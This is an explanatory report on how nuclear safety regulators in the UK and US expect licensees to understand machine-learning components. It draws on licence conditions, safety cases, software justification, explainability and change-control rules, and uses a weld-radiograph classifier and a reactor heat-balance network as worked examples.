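# What Safety Regulators Require Licensees to Understand About AI Components

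## Who must understand an AI component, and what there is to understand

Nuclear power stations, chemical works and airlines operate under permission from a safety regulator. The organisation that holds the permission is responsible for every system its safety depends on, and regulators expect it to understand those systems well enough to control them. Machine learning makes this harder because engineers can normally trace the behaviour of protection software to a written requirement, whereas a machine-learning system's behaviour comes from its training data and nobody wrote it down. Regulators and operators are still working out how much of such a system the organisation must understand, and which of its people must do so.

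In a nuclear plant, a crack in a steel pipe's weld can grow until the pipe leaks radioactive material, so a radiographer X-rays each weld and examines the film for cracks, pores and places where the metal did not fuse. A contractor might offer a machine-learning model to examine the films first and sort them into "cleared" and "defect". A qualified radiographer would then review every film in the defect pile, but only an occasional sample of the cleared ones. This would be faster, but if the model cleared the film of a cracked weld, the weld would probably go into the plant without anyone having looked at that film. Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station brought a similar proposal to the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) covers the trial that followed.

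### The licensee and its safety case

A licensee is the organisation that holds the permission to operate a hazardous installation. In Great Britain, the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 prohibits anyone from operating a nuclear reactor without a site licence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) may grant a licence only to a corporate body and must attach conditions, and the holder cannot transfer it, according to 39 Essex Chambers' overview, *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*. Under ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), the licence must be in force before construction that matters for nuclear safety starts, typically with the first structural concrete, and the applicant must have the competence and resources to run the installation safely.

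A licensee that buys a component from a specialist keeps all of these responsibilities. In its policy on AI, ONR (2024) accepts that dutyholders (the UK term for organisations with legal safety duties, including licensees) may hand some governance work to suppliers, but the dutyholder remains legally accountable. This also makes practical sense, because the contractor knows how it trained the weld model but may not know what a given pipe carries, what stands next to it, or whether the site changed its X-ray equipment last month. The licensee is in a position to put those facts together. In *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities*, ONR therefore expects the licensee to demonstrate sufficient knowledge of the plant's design for all operations on its site.

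British regulators use the phrase "intelligent customer" for a licensee that can specify what it needs from a contractor, judge what it receives and take responsibility for it. This standard is hard to meet for AI. ONR found in its trial that the nuclear sector's skills in this area are currently limited, and it warned that intellectual property may make it harder for licensees to get evidence from vendors about a component or its training data. If a contractor won't show which films were used to train the weld model, the licensee is still responsible for the model but can't fully inspect it.

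The licensee explains why it thinks the plant is safe in a safety case. ONR's *Safety cases*, the current guide for its inspectors, defines this as "a structured argument, supported by evidence, to justify nuclear safety" at each stage of an installation's life. A safety case consists of claims, arguments for those claims, and evidence for the arguments. For the pipe, the claim might be that no weld with an unacceptable defect enters service. The argument might be that the model flags nearly all such welds, that a radiographer confirms what it flags, and that a later pressure test would expose some of those missed. The evidence would include the model's test results, data on radiographers' performance, and records of past pressure tests. The licensee uses the case to produce practical instructions, including operating limits, maintenance schedules, and training requirements.

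ONR says that owning a safety case requires, among other things, understanding the case, its assumptions and its limits, and having the technical ability to act on work that others have done. A licensee would fall short if it pasted the contractor's test report into its safety case but could not say which kinds of weld the test covered. ONR replaced two older guides with this one in 2026. According to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), the aim is to return to safety cases that dutyholders use in running the plant, after years in which many served mainly to satisfy the regulatory process.

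### Rules that set goals and rules that prescribe methods

Some rules tell an organisation exactly what to do. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forrest and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Alan Turing Institute and the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives two examples. Technical standards for welded tanks fix the share of welds that must be radiographed, from 1% to 100% depending on the weld type, the thickness and the strength of the steel. No cracking is ever permissible in pressure vessels. An inspector can check compliance with the radiography rule by counting the radiographs.

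UK nuclear safety law, by contrast, mostly states what the licensee must achieve and leaves the method open. The central goal is that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The licensee must keep reducing risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This goal neither allows nor forbids machine learning. The licensee may use the weld model if it can show that the whole arrangement, including the radiographer and the pressure test, keeps the risk ALARP compared with the alternatives, one of which is to keep having people read every film.

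ONR, assessing its own framework, regards this as an advantage over rules-based regimes, where new technology often has to wait for legislation and standards to mature. But judgements under goal-setting law usually rely on established good practice, and ONR acknowledges in the same report that good practice for AI in the nuclear sector is only now emerging and has yet to go through extensive use and regulatory scrutiny. A licensee that wants to use the weld model therefore has to build much of its argument itself, with few precedents to follow.

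### How a trained model gets its behaviour

The weld model uses supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples already labelled with the right answer. The model receives each film as a grid of numbers giving the brightness at each point. It combines these numbers with many adjustable values, called parameters, in a long series of calculations that produces a score for each possible label, such as sound, cracked or porous. Before training, the parameters are more or less arbitrary, so the scores are useless. The training program compares a film's scores with the label an expert gave it, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. The developers then test the model on films they kept out of training.

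Di Francesco and colleagues built a classifier of this kind and tested it on 246 radiographs. It labelled 62 of the 64 cracked welds as cracked and the other 2 as free of any anomaly. It raised a false alarm on 5 of the 77 sound welds. Sixty-four cracked welds is a small sample for a safety argument. Under the researchers' statistical analysis, which starts from no preference among the labels, 2 misses in 64 are compatible with a true miss rate between about 1% and about 10%.

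Nobody writes a rule for what a crack looks like. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy produced for ONR, concludes from this that the training data become the model's specification. If engineers could state the correct output for every possible film, they could probably program the task without machine learning. So there are two specifications, the written one ("find unacceptable defects") and the one implicit in the data, and they can differ without anybody noticing. For example, if the training data contain hardly any cracks at the edge of the weld, the model may well miss them, even though the written requirement covers them. The problem is worse when manufacturers are careful, because they produce few defective welds to train on, so ONR suggests that developers consider at the outset whether synthetic images or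 films from other applications would be suitable.

It is also hard to predict from a test how the model will handle other films. According to Adelard, the output of such a model often varies irregularly with its input, so correct answers on two similar films are weak evidence about a third that lies between them. Retraining the weld model to catch one kind of crack it missed also changes its behaviour on every film, including those it used to label correctly, so the developers have to repeat the whole test. When a programmer corrects a line of ordinary code, by contrast, other engineers can usually work out what else the correction affects.

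A static model keeps the parameters it had when training ended. A continuously learning model goes on adjusting them in service, which can help where steels, equipment or defects change slowly over the years, but the model in service is then no longer the one that was tested. Adelard reasons that the licensee would have to show that every possible change is safe, considers this infeasible in most cases, and assumes static models for most of its analysis. ONR's *Licence condition handbook* defines a modification as any alteration to plants, operations, processes or safety cases, among other things. On a plain reading, installing a retrained weld model would be a modification that the licence requires the licensee to control, and so would each update by a model that retrained itself every night.

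A static model's error rate can still change, even though its parameters are fixed. If the site buys a new X-ray set that gives grainier films, the model will receive inputs unlike those in its training data, and the old test results may no longer apply.

### What there is to understand, and who needs it

"Understanding the weld model" can mean at least five things, and a person may have a good grasp of one and none of another.

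| Object of understanding | What it covers | In the weld example |
|---|---|---|
| Role | What the plant relies on the component to do, and what other protection there is | The model sorts the films; a radiographer reviews flagged films and samples the rest; a pressure test follows |
| Consequences of failure | What happens in the plant when the output is wrong | After a missed crack, a pipe may leak; after a false alarm, someone repeats work for nothing |
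| Operating envelope | The conditions in which the licensee permits its use | The steels, wall thicknesses, X-ray equipment and film quality for which there is test evidence |
| Failure modes | The ways in which the output goes wrong, and how often | Pores that the model labels as sound metal; fine cracks that it misses on a faint film |
| Internal workings | How the component turns an input into an output | The structure of the network, its parameters, the features of the image that drive its scores |

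ONR names three groups inside the organisation who use a safety case: the people who work directly with the plant, the managers who need accurate information for their decisions, and the technical staff who write and maintain the case. The regulator reviews it from outside.

Management decides whether to use the weld model and which other checks to keep. To do so, it needs to know the model's role, the consequences of its errors and a realistic estimate of its error rate. Di Francesco and colleagues compared the costs of having an inspector read every film with those of a mixed arrangement, in which the inspector sees only the films that the model labels with one of the two more serious defects. For a sound weld, the mixed arrangement had an expected cost of about £44, against £350 for the inspector. For a cracked weld, it had an expected cost of about £3,441, against £1,350, because a cracked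 weld that the model labels as sound never reaches the inspector and may fail in service. If cracks were the only defect, the mixed arrangement would be the better choice only where more than 87.2% of the welds were sound. Sites should not adopt this threshold, because the costs are illustrative and the analysis assumes an inspector who never errs, which the researchers concede is unrealistic. But the choice depended on error rates, the share of bad welds and the cost of a failure, all of which a manager can weigh without knowing how the network computes its scores.

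The licensee's engineers need to understand the most. They have to relate the model's errors, such as labelling some porous welds as sound, to the plant, such as which pipes can tolerate pores. ONR concluded from its trial that this takes knowledge of both AI and the application. The engineers also set the operating envelope and have to notice when the site drifts out of it. They need to understand at least the parts of the internal workings that bear on these tasks, such as how the software prepares an image before classifying it and what the training data contained. Neither they nor the contractor can fully explain the model parameter by parameter. Adelard considers it infeasible to trace how a deficiency in the input to a complex model carries through to its output.

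The radiographer reviews one film at a time and has only minutes for each. ONR suggests that operators would benefit from knowing the fundamentals of how the system works, its intended scope, its failure modes and its limitations. In practice, the last three are the most useful to the radiographer. A radiographer who knows that the model was never tested on a certain steel can disregard its results for welds in that steel. It also helps to know which defects the model misses. In the test by Di Francesco and colleagues, 7 of the 9 defective welds that the classifier labelled as sound were porous, which would be a reason to look for pores when sampling the films it cleared.

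ONR's inspectors judge whether the licensee's understanding is good enough. They don't run the model or own the safety case, but they need to know enough about every row in the table to ask difficult questions and recognise poor answers. For example, they might ask whether the test films came from this site's X-ray equipment or a laboratory's, or who decided that sampling one cleared film in fifty was enough, and on what evidence. ONR accepts that its own staff need the same mixture of AI and plant knowledge as the licensee's.

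Explaining an output that the model has already given is also different from predicting what it will do next. Di Francesco and colleagues explained why their classifier had labelled one film correctly by mapping the pixels that most influenced the score, and the dark line where weld metal was missing stood out. A prediction is a justified statement about films the model has not yet processed, such as how many cracked welds in a thousand it will label as sound. The pixel map does not provide that figure, but the 64 test films of cracked welds support an estimate, within wide limits and only for similar films.

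## What the UK nuclear regulator's texts require

A British nuclear licensee's duty to understand an AI component comes from texts that differ in legal force. The site licence binds the licensee. ONR's inspectors use its principles and guides to judge whether the licensee has met its duties, and a 2024 policy sets out how ONR applies these texts to AI.

| Text | Force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
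| Site licence conditions | Law; a breach is an offence | Trained and qualified people, a safety case, enough staff |
| Safety Assessment Principles | Guidance for ONR's inspectors | Effective understanding of the site's hazards |
| Assessment guides | More detailed guidance for inspectors | A two-part justification of software; an intelligent customer |
| AI policy of 2024 | Statement of ONR's approach | Explainability in proportion to the safety claim |
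| Research of 2021 and 2026 | None; advice to ONR | Levels of understanding; a list of competences |

### The licence conditions

ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to a nuclear site licence. Four of them bear most directly on what people must know, in the February 2017 wording that ONR reproduces in its handbook:

- Condition 10 (training): the licensee must have adequate arrangements to train everyone on the site who is responsible for operations that may affect safety.
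- Condition 12 (qualified staff): only suitably qualified and experienced people may carry out duties that could affect the safety of operations. Where appropriate, the licensee must also appoint "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise those operations.
- Condition 14 (safety documentation): the licensee must have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases, from design through to decommissioning.
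- Condition 36 (organisational capability): the licensee must keep enough money and staff to operate the site safely, and must control any reorganisation that may affect safety.

None of the four mentions software or AI, or uses the word "understand". ONR says most of the standard conditions set goals, so a licensee that starts using machine learning has to work out for itself which jobs now affect safety and what the people in those jobs need to know. In the weld example, Condition 12 would on a plain reading cover the radiographer who samples the cleared films and the engineer who sets the score at which the model flags a film. It would probably also cover whoever decides that a new X-ray set is similar enough to the old one, which might once have been only a purchasing decision.

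Under Condition 23, the safety case for an operation must identify the limits necessary for safety, and the licensee must keep to them at all times. If the safety case limits the weld model to certain steels and wall thicknesses for safety, using it on other pipes would breach the licence. If the licensee cut the number of radiographers after installing the model, Condition 36 would require it to justify the cut separately, with documents, however good the case for the model was.

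ONR's inspectors must decide whether a licensee's arrangements are "adequate", and ONR publishes guides to help them. *Licence Condition 12*, the guide on qualified staff, describes its guidance as neither exhaustive nor mandatory. For Condition 14, ONR suggests that inspectors check whether qualified people fill the relevant safety-case roles and what specific training people in key roles receive. A licensee can depart from the guidance, but must then persuade the inspector that its arrangements are adequate.

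### The principles and the intelligent customer

The explicit demand for understanding comes from ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, the expectations against which its specialists assess safety cases. Under principle FP.4, dutyholders must demonstrate "effective understanding and control of the hazards posed by a site". The principles are not law, but ONR may take enforcement action if it judges that a shortfall, such as inadequate governance, breaches the dutyholder's licence conditions or legal duty to reduce risk.

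FP.4 concerns hazards, so a component matters under it because of its effect on them. Adelard examined how this applies to machine learning in *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a review it wrote for ONR. It took FP.4 to mean that licensees must understand what their safety systems can and cannot do, and the consequences if those systems fail. It then asked how far, and in what sense, a licensee can understand a trained model, and concluded that ONR needed to clarify this.

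Two of the management principles are more demanding: experts must have a detailed and up-to-date understanding of the safety of their facilities, and the organisation should understand why actual outcomes differ from intended ones. If the weld model clears a cracked weld, the licensee has to find out why. The 2021 reviewers thought that these principles might imply fully explainable AI, but that a licensee might partly meet them by analysing the type of failure. Engineers could check whether the training films included cracks of that size in that steel, and whether the software had loaded the film correctly. If they found a gap in the training films or a loading error, they could correct it without tracing the calculation through the network.

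Under the principles, the licensee should be an intelligent customer for contractors' work, which includes setting suitable standards and supervising the work. According to ONR's guide on the subject, the licensee must also understand its hazards and have enough competent staff of its own to do this. The review for ONR concluded that both texts are compatible with "black box" systems in the plant and do not need clarifying.

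This seems right for a model whose calculations nobody can follow, but it is less convincing where the vendor keeps the training data secret. In *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), its guide to assessing safety software, ONR expects manufacturers of ready-made devices to supply significant information, because some of the necessary checks need access to the code.

### How a licensee justifies safety software

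That guide explains how inspectors should apply principle ESS.27, on computer-based safety systems. A typical system might shut a reactor down if the pressure in its cooling circuit exceeds a limit. Engineers can use records of similar valves to estimate how often a valve will fail, but this method rarely works for software, which fails because of mistakes in its design. The licensee therefore has to justify the software in two parts, which ONR calls legs.

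Production excellence is a demonstration that the developers did every part of the work well, from the first specification to the commissioned system. They follow accepted standards, work under a quality management system and test every function. They also check each stage against the one before it, comparing the design with the written requirements and then the code with the design. Before the system goes to the site, people who had no part in specifying or designing it test the complete system. A further test shows that it works with the plant.

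Independent confidence-building measures are checks on the finished product by a team independent of the supplier. The team analyses the code, examines how the supplier designed and produced it, and assesses the test programme. ONR wants this team to use different methods from the supplier's wherever reasonably practicable, presumably because similar methods tend to miss similar mistakes. If the team finds a significant number of faults, the licensee must, besides correcting them, re-examine the production process for similar errors and then repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected system works.

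The amount of work depends on the claim. Engineers express the claim as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails when it is called on to act. ONR's guide contains several limits:

- A licensee should generally claim no better than about 3 failures in 10 demands for a computer-based system, unless it has a sufficiently robust justification. The two-part procedure is a way of providing one.
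- The best figure that ONR considers justifiable for any single computer-based safety system is 1 failure in 10,000 demands, with current techniques.
- If several low-integrity systems each reduce the risk a little in the same accident sequence, the licensee should claim no better than about 1 failure in 10 for all of them together. Otherwise it should consider treating each one as a full safety system.

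The last limit matters for AI because a plant could easily acquire several advisory models, each with a small claimed benefit. The models might share a weakness, and it is hard to tell in advance how likely they are to fail together.

Statistical testing can support a numerical claim. A system whose true probability of failure is *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure. For *p* = 1 in 10,000, this chance falls to 1% at about 46,000 tests, the number ONR gives for demonstrating that probability with 99% confidence. At the same confidence level, a claim of 1 in 1,000 needs about 4,600 tests, and 1 in 10 needs 44. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble the demands the system will meet in service and that the testers know the right response to each.

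### Why a trained model strains both parts

Production excellence works because each stage of development can be checked against the one before. A trained model has no intermediate design between the written requirement and its parameters. Developers can still manage their data carefully, record every version and follow a defined process. However, Adelard doubts in its 2026 research that complying with a standard would bring the usual benefit for most machine-learning models, because one stage can no longer be used to find and remove faults from another. Choosing a standard is also hard, since development is often experimental and any account of good practice may soon be out of date.

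The independent team has a similar problem. It can analyse the program that runs the model and prove, for example, that it will never crash. But this doesn't show whether the model recognises cracks, which depends on the parameters, so the team mostly has to test the model from outside. ONR's principles call for a test of every system function, and the 2021 reviewers asked what this could mean when the specification is embedded in the training data.

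Adelard goes further and argues that testing alone is very unlikely to give the necessary confidence, because there are too many possible inputs and the output varies irregularly between them. This is a strong objection to any claim that the model is right on every input, but a weaker one to a statistical claim. To show that a model misses fewer than 1 in 10 cracks on a certain kind of film, the licensee needs a representative sample of such films, and doesn't need to know how the model behaves on every film outside it. Adelard itself considers it more practical to treat a trained model's errors as random.

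But the statistical route doesn't fit ONR's guide very well. ONR wants the case for software to rest mainly on deterministic methods, meaning analysis of the design and code, with statistical testing in support where appropriate. The case for a trained model would have to rest mainly on statistics. The guide's treatment of faults is also hard to apply, because errors found by independent checkers normally cast doubt on how the supplier made the software, whereas everyone expects a trained model to make some errors.

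How serious this is depends on what the two parts are for, and the review for ONR found that the texts allow several readings. On one reading, each part must show on its own that the software is fit for use. On another, production excellence shows this, and the independent checks concentrate on its weak points. On a third, production excellence shows only that the process and its products were good, and the independent checks must show fitness for use. The third reading is the most favourable to a trained model, because extensive independent testing could then supply much of the evidence. In its 2023 guide, ONR allows a stronger case on one part to reduce what it requires of the other, but requires both to be sound. That edition made no technical changes to the previous one, and ONR has scheduled the next major review for December 2026.

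### The 2024 policy on explainability

ONR published its AI policy in April 2024, after two Secretaries of State asked how its regulation aligned with the government's five principles for AI. It later wrote a joint paper on AI with the US and Canadian nuclear regulators. The policy applies the same principles to AI as to any other technology, with no separate rulebook. It requires a system's explainability to be proportionate to the significance of the safety or security claim that the dutyholder makes for it.

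The level of explainability ONR expects depends on the AI's role. At the low end, the AI works in parallel with conventional measures that can control the risk effectively, and the dutyholder only has to demonstrate that a failure of the AI could not lead to a bad outcome for safety or security. At the high end, the AI performs a safety-critical or security-critical function, and "the level of explainability expected would be correspondingly higher". In both cases ONR expects dutyholders to understand and be able to explain the potential impact of a failure.

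At the low end, the demonstration is mostly about the plant. The licensee explains what else controls the risk and why those controls would still work if the model's output were wrong, but does not have to explain how the network reaches its scores. This makes the rule practical, because the licensee already has engineers who know the plant.

The rule for the high end is much less definite, because ONR does not say whether "higher" means better test evidence, an account of individual decisions, or both. ONR may have had little reason to settle this in 2024, when nobody in the civil nuclear sector had yet used AI to deliver a critical safety or security function.

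### A low-claim case and a high-claim case

Suppose that a qualified radiographer continues to read every weld film and records a verdict before the weld model examines the film. If the model reports a defect that the radiographer did not, a second radiographer looks at the film. The licensee makes no claims for the model in its safety case. Adelard suggests a similar use, in which an AI system alerts an operator when its result differs from the operator's.

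To satisfy the policy, the licensee would go through the ways in which the model can be wrong:

- The model misses a crack. The radiographer has already read the film, so the plant is no worse off than before.
- The model reports a crack in a sound weld. Someone spends time on a second reading. At the false-alarm rate of the classifier described earlier, this would mean about 65 extra readings for every 1,000 sound welds. The licensee should check that this does not leave the radiographers with too little time for their own films.
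- The model labels a weld as sound after the radiographer has reported a crack. If the radiographer then withdraws the report, the model has made the plant less safe. The licensee can prevent this with a rule that the model's output may add a review but never cancel a reported defect.

Radiographers who know that a model will check their work may also gradually become less careful in reading films. The licensee could guard against this by occasionally inserting films with known defects and recording how many the radiographers find. With these arrangements, it could make the demonstration without knowing how the network works internally.

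Under the contractor's original proposal, the licensee would have to claim more for the same model, because nobody would read most of the cleared films. The licensee could no longer say that a failure of the model is harmless. It would need at least a defensible error rate for films from its own site, and good reasons to think that the rate will hold.

For the high-claim case, suppose a model reads temperatures, pressures and neutron measurements, and shuts the reactor down when it detects early signs of a fault in the core. The licensee wants to claim that the model will fail to act at most once in 1,000 demands.

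The licensee would first have to justify the complexity. ONR expects a licensee to show why it needs a computer-based safety system at all, and the 2021 reviewers thought that a safety case for AI would very likely also have to show why nothing simpler could do the job. The licensee would then have to provide both parts of the software justification. Statistical testing alone would take about 4,600 tests without a failure. Real core faults are rare, so nearly all of the tests would use simulated ones, and the result would be only as reliable as the simulator. If the model failed a test, the developers would have to retrain it and start the count again.

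The licensee could not rely on an operator to step in either, because another of ONR's principles is that a fast-acting fault should not require human intervention in the first 30 minutes. The most important safety functions need two or more different systems, and ONR expects one of them not to be computer-based.

Finally, the licensee would have to explain the model to a "correspondingly higher" level. Adelard reports that current AI technologies cannot meaningfully explain why they produced a certain output, although some simpler models, such as decision trees, are easier to follow. It thinks AI is most likely not an option in certain highly critical applications. On this evidence, the case would probably fail. The licensee might do better to leave the shutdown to a conventional system, make no safety claim for the model, and use it to give the operators an early warning. This would again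 be a low-claim case, provided that a false or missing warning could do no harm.

### How much understanding is enough

ONR's policy gives no scale between the two ends, but the 2021 review had proposed one with three levels of understanding that a regulator could check. The reviewers concluded that the Safety Assessment Principles were strong, but that the guidance beneath them needed interpretation before anyone could apply it to machine learning. They distinguished explaining a system's actions from predicting them, and found neither feasible for most commercial AI products.

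| Level | What the responsible people should be able to do | In the weld example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State how reliable the component is in this use and how someone measured it; know how the method works in outline and whether it keeps learning | Give the share of cracks that the model misses on this site's films; know that its parameters are fixed |
| 2 | Know the scope of the training data in detail, and so where the model is extrapolating; know in broad terms why it made a decision | Know that the training films included no welds in a certain steel; know that a dark line drove the score |
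| 3 | Walk through past and hypothetical decisions in detail, with reasons that a person can follow | Explain why the model cleared this film, and what it would have done if the pore had been larger |

The level required would depend on how critical the component is to safety and how much it does without human involvement. A model that gives advice on a minor matter would need the least, and a fully automatic protection system the most. The reviewers expected that fully explainable AI would be unnecessary in most circumstances. They compared AI with probabilistic fracture mechanics, which engineers use to estimate the chance that a flawed metal part will break. People can reasonably claim to understand a safety case that uses these calculations even if they don't follow the calculations in detail.

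Specialists understand fracture mechanics, and a manager who relies on a result can ask one of them to check it. No specialist can check a large neural network's reasoning in the same way. The comparison therefore supports letting managers and operators work with less than a full explanation, but it doesn't remove the need for other evidence, such as test results, that the model works.

In 2021, the reviewers thought existing technology could meet levels 1 and 2, while level 3 was beyond most commercial products. Their judgement about the second half of level 2 now looks optimistic for some models. Their example was a vehicle that chooses the fastest route and records the alternatives in a log file, and its choices are much easier to explain than the outputs of a network that classifies images. Level 1 and knowledge of the training data look more achievable, and they are what a licensee most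 needs to set an operating envelope.

The review also identified a conflict in the principles on human factors. One principle calls for designs that depend as little as possible on human action to keep the plant safe, but a common response to doubts about an AI component is to have a person check its output. The reviewers suggested that this principle might assume engineered systems are more reliable than people, and that ONR might need to clarify how to balance reliance on people against reliance on engineered systems.

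### What operators should be able to do

If a licensee does rely on people to check the model, Conditions 10 and 12 oblige it to train them and make sure they are qualified. Adelard lists six competences for operators of AI systems in its 2026 research, most or all of them taken from existing literature:

- digital literacy, which includes noticing and resolving problems with the technology;
- computational literacy, a grasp of basic ideas such as algorithms and logic;
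- AI and data literacy, which covers how AI systems work, how they might fail, and how to judge the quality of data;
- linguistic literacy, chiefly for systems that operators use through ordinary language;
- ethical literacy, for questions such as accountability and fairness;
- knowledge of the nuclear application and its context.

Adelard's explanation of the last item contains the most demanding requirement. To understand and eventually "own" an AI system's output, operators need to be able, in a sense, to do the task themselves, either manually or with conventional tools. For example, a radiographer who can read a film can examine a weld that the model has cleared and disagree with the result, which someone who only knows about neural networks would have no basis for doing.

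This is hard to apply where AI does something people cannot, such as finding a pattern in thousands of sensor readings. Adelard says elsewhere in the same research that failures in such uses are likely to be harder to detect, because neither the operators nor a conventional monitoring system may be able to tell whether the output is right. The words "in a sense" may cover an operator who can check an answer but not produce it, but Adelard does not explain them.

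The review for ONR cited the "ironies of automation", the finding that operators can lose expertise as automation increases and then cope less well with difficult situations. A licensee that wants its radiographers to catch the model's mistakes would probably have to keep them reading many films unaided, which would take up some of the time the model was meant to save.

The list is advice to ONR, so a licensee would not break the law merely by leaving out linguistic literacy. Adelard does not treat the list as complete and recommends further research to define the competences, behaviours and mindset that people who use AI need. It also recommends further research on explainability in nuclear operations. ONR has required explainability in proportion to the safety claim since 2024.

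## What US, Canadian and international nuclear texts require

American nuclear rules are more prescriptive than British ones. A British licensee has to work out from a goal what its people need to know, whereas an American licensee can often look it up. The sources are the regulations of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which form part of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR), and the NRC's more than 500 regulatory guides. Hardly any of this material concerns AI. The NRC considers how an AI tool would affect activities that it already regulates, rather than regulating AI as a standalone technology. Licensees therefore have to apply rules that the NRC wrote with pumps, pipes and conventional software in mind.

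### Quality assurance and training

Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 contains 18 quality-assurance criteria for equipment that prevents or limits accidents. Three of them bear most directly on how well a licensee must understand a component:

- Organisation (Criterion I): the licensee may delegate quality-assurance work to contractors but remains responsible for it.
- Design control (Criterion III): people other than the original designers must check the design, for example by reviewing it, by repeating the calculation with a different method, or by testing. If the licensee relies on tests instead of other checks, they must cover the most adverse conditions in the design.
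- Corrective action (Criterion XVI): after a significant quality problem, the licensee must find the cause and prevent a repetition.

Design control is hard to apply to a trained model. Engineers who test a pump know which conditions are the most adverse, such as the highest water temperature, but the worst input for a neural network may be an ordinary-looking combination of readings that nobody thought to try. Repeating the calculation with a different method is more promising than testing, at least where a conventional method exists.

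Corrective action is also harder. Developers may be able to retrain a model until a particular error goes away, but the licensee still wouldn't know what caused the error or whether similar ones remain. A gap in the training data, such as a lack of winter records, would probably count as a cause, as under the similar British principle.

The training rule, 10 CFR 50.120, covers nine groups of staff, including electricians, engineers and the shift technical advisor, a post the NRC introduced after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The licensee must analyse each job, derive learning objectives from the analysis, train and test people against them, and revise the training based on how people perform at work. Reactor operators also need a personal licence from the NRC under 10 CFR Part 55. Their written examination can cover the design and functions of control and safety systems, including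 their signals, interlocks and failure modes.

The British licence conditions contain no such list. If a trained model became part of an American plant's control system, the NRC could examine operators on how the model fails, so someone at the plant would first have to determine how it fails.

### A trained model under the change rule

Under 10 CFR 50.59, a US licensee may make many changes to its plant without prior NRC approval. Its own engineers answer a fixed series of questions to decide whether a change needs that approval.

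Suppose a plant's computer calculates the reactor's thermal power from the flow and temperature of the water entering the steam generators. Operators use the result, called the heat balance, to keep the reactor below its licensed power. Deposits have built up in the flow meter, which now reads slightly high, so the plant runs a little below its limit and loses revenue. A vendor offers a neural network that estimates the true flow from other sensors. If the network underestimates the flow, the operators could unknowingly run the reactor above its limit. The plant's accident analyses assume a starting power of up to 102% of the licensed level.

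The engineers would go through these steps:

1. Does the rule cover the change? It applies to the plant and procedures as the licensee describes them in its final safety analysis report, which also contains the accident analyses. If the report describes the heat balance or relies on its accuracy, the engineers go on to the next step.
2. Does the change alter the technical specifications, the operating limits and checks that form part of the licence? If these name the heat balance as the reference for adjusting the neutron detectors, and the new estimate no longer fits that description, the licensee needs a licence amendment.
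3. Would accidents, or malfunctions of equipment important to safety, become more frequent or more harmful by more than a minimal amount? The engineers need evidence of how often the network errs compared with the old calculation. They don't necessarily need a number, and can argue from the quality of the design and from operating experience.
4. Could the change cause an accident of a different type from those in the report, or a malfunction with a different result?
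5. Would the plant exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material, such as the metal cladding of the fuel?
6. Does the change depart from a method that the licensee used in its safety analyses? The heat balance monitors the running plant, so in this example it does not.
7. If every answer is no, the engineers write down their reasons, and the licensee can install the network. It must send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every two years. If any answer is yes, the NRC must approve a licence amendment first.

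The question about malfunctions in step 4 probably matters most. Before 1999, the engineers had to ask whether a malfunction of a different *type* was possible. A neural network would almost certainly have failed that test, because it can go wrong in ways a simple formula cannot. Engineers now ask whether a malfunction could have a different *result*. If the network could show 100% while the reactor ran at 104%, an accident could start from a power level that nobody had analysed, and the licensee would need prior approval.

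The licensee could avoid this by limiting the network's effect, for example by keeping the old calculation running and never letting the network lower the displayed power by more than 1.5 percentage points. If the old calculation never understates the power by more than half a point, no network error could take the reactor beyond 102%. The engineers could then answer the question without knowing how the network makes its estimates, although they would need to know the heat balance and the accident analyses very well. They would have to repeat the evaluation for each retrained version, but much of their reasoning would still apply while the limit stayed in place.

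AI may also help write these evaluations. An NRC workshop agenda included a talk by the company Nuclearn on how AI is changing 50.59 paperwork. An engineer who signs an AI-drafted evaluation would still need to be able to defend each answer.

Step 6 applies, however, if the trained model replaces a calculation in the safety analysis, such as one that predicts fuel temperature after a pipe breaks. The licensee may switch to another method without an amendment only if the NRC has already approved that method for the same use. If the licensee changes just one element of its existing method, the results must be conservative or essentially the same as before.

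The NRC proposed to relax this in 2026. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, licensees could use numerical risk results to show that an increase is no more than minimal. They could also change methods without the NRC review previously required, if they adopt an acceptable programme of verification, validation and uncertainty analysis. The package, in which Power Magazine counts 17 measures, also streamlines quality-assurance criteria. It follows from an executive order of 23 May 2025, which the NRC says requires it to issue final rules within 18 months, or by late November 2026.

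Numerical risk results will be of little use for a trained model unless someone can estimate how often it fails. The change on methods could matter much more, because it might let a licensee adopt a machine-learning method that NRC reviewers haven't examined. The licensee's engineers would then be the main safeguard, so they would need to understand the method at least as well as those reviewers do now.

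### What the NRC found when it checked its own rules

In June 2023 the NRC began assessing whether its regulations and guides could accommodate AI. Its contractor, the Southwest Research Institute, reported the results in October 2024. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the institute looked for potential gaps by asking whether a licensee could use AI within the scope of a guide, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow this, and whether it gave adequate guidance for evaluating the AI. The institute found 71 guides with potential gaps and sorted them into eight categories.

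The NRC concludes from this that its framework is "generally sufficient", with some areas that may need clarification. This seems fair as an answer to the first two questions but rather generous as an answer to the third. Four of the findings are relevant to understanding:

- Human actions: many guides imply that a person will test, monitor or report something. The institute saw the main potential for conflict here, although most regulations specify only that someone or something must complete the action.
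- Calculations: the regulations generally leave the method open, but the existing guidance is mostly insufficient for evaluating a calculation that uses AI. There are two exceptions to the open choice of method. For models of emergency core cooling and of fracture toughness (a metal's resistance to cracking), the regulations call for models based on physics.
- Safety software: the guides are adequate for AI as for other software, but may need additions.
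- Training: it is unclear whether operators should train only on the controls that people still operate, and whether AI systems should include a switch for handing control to an operator.

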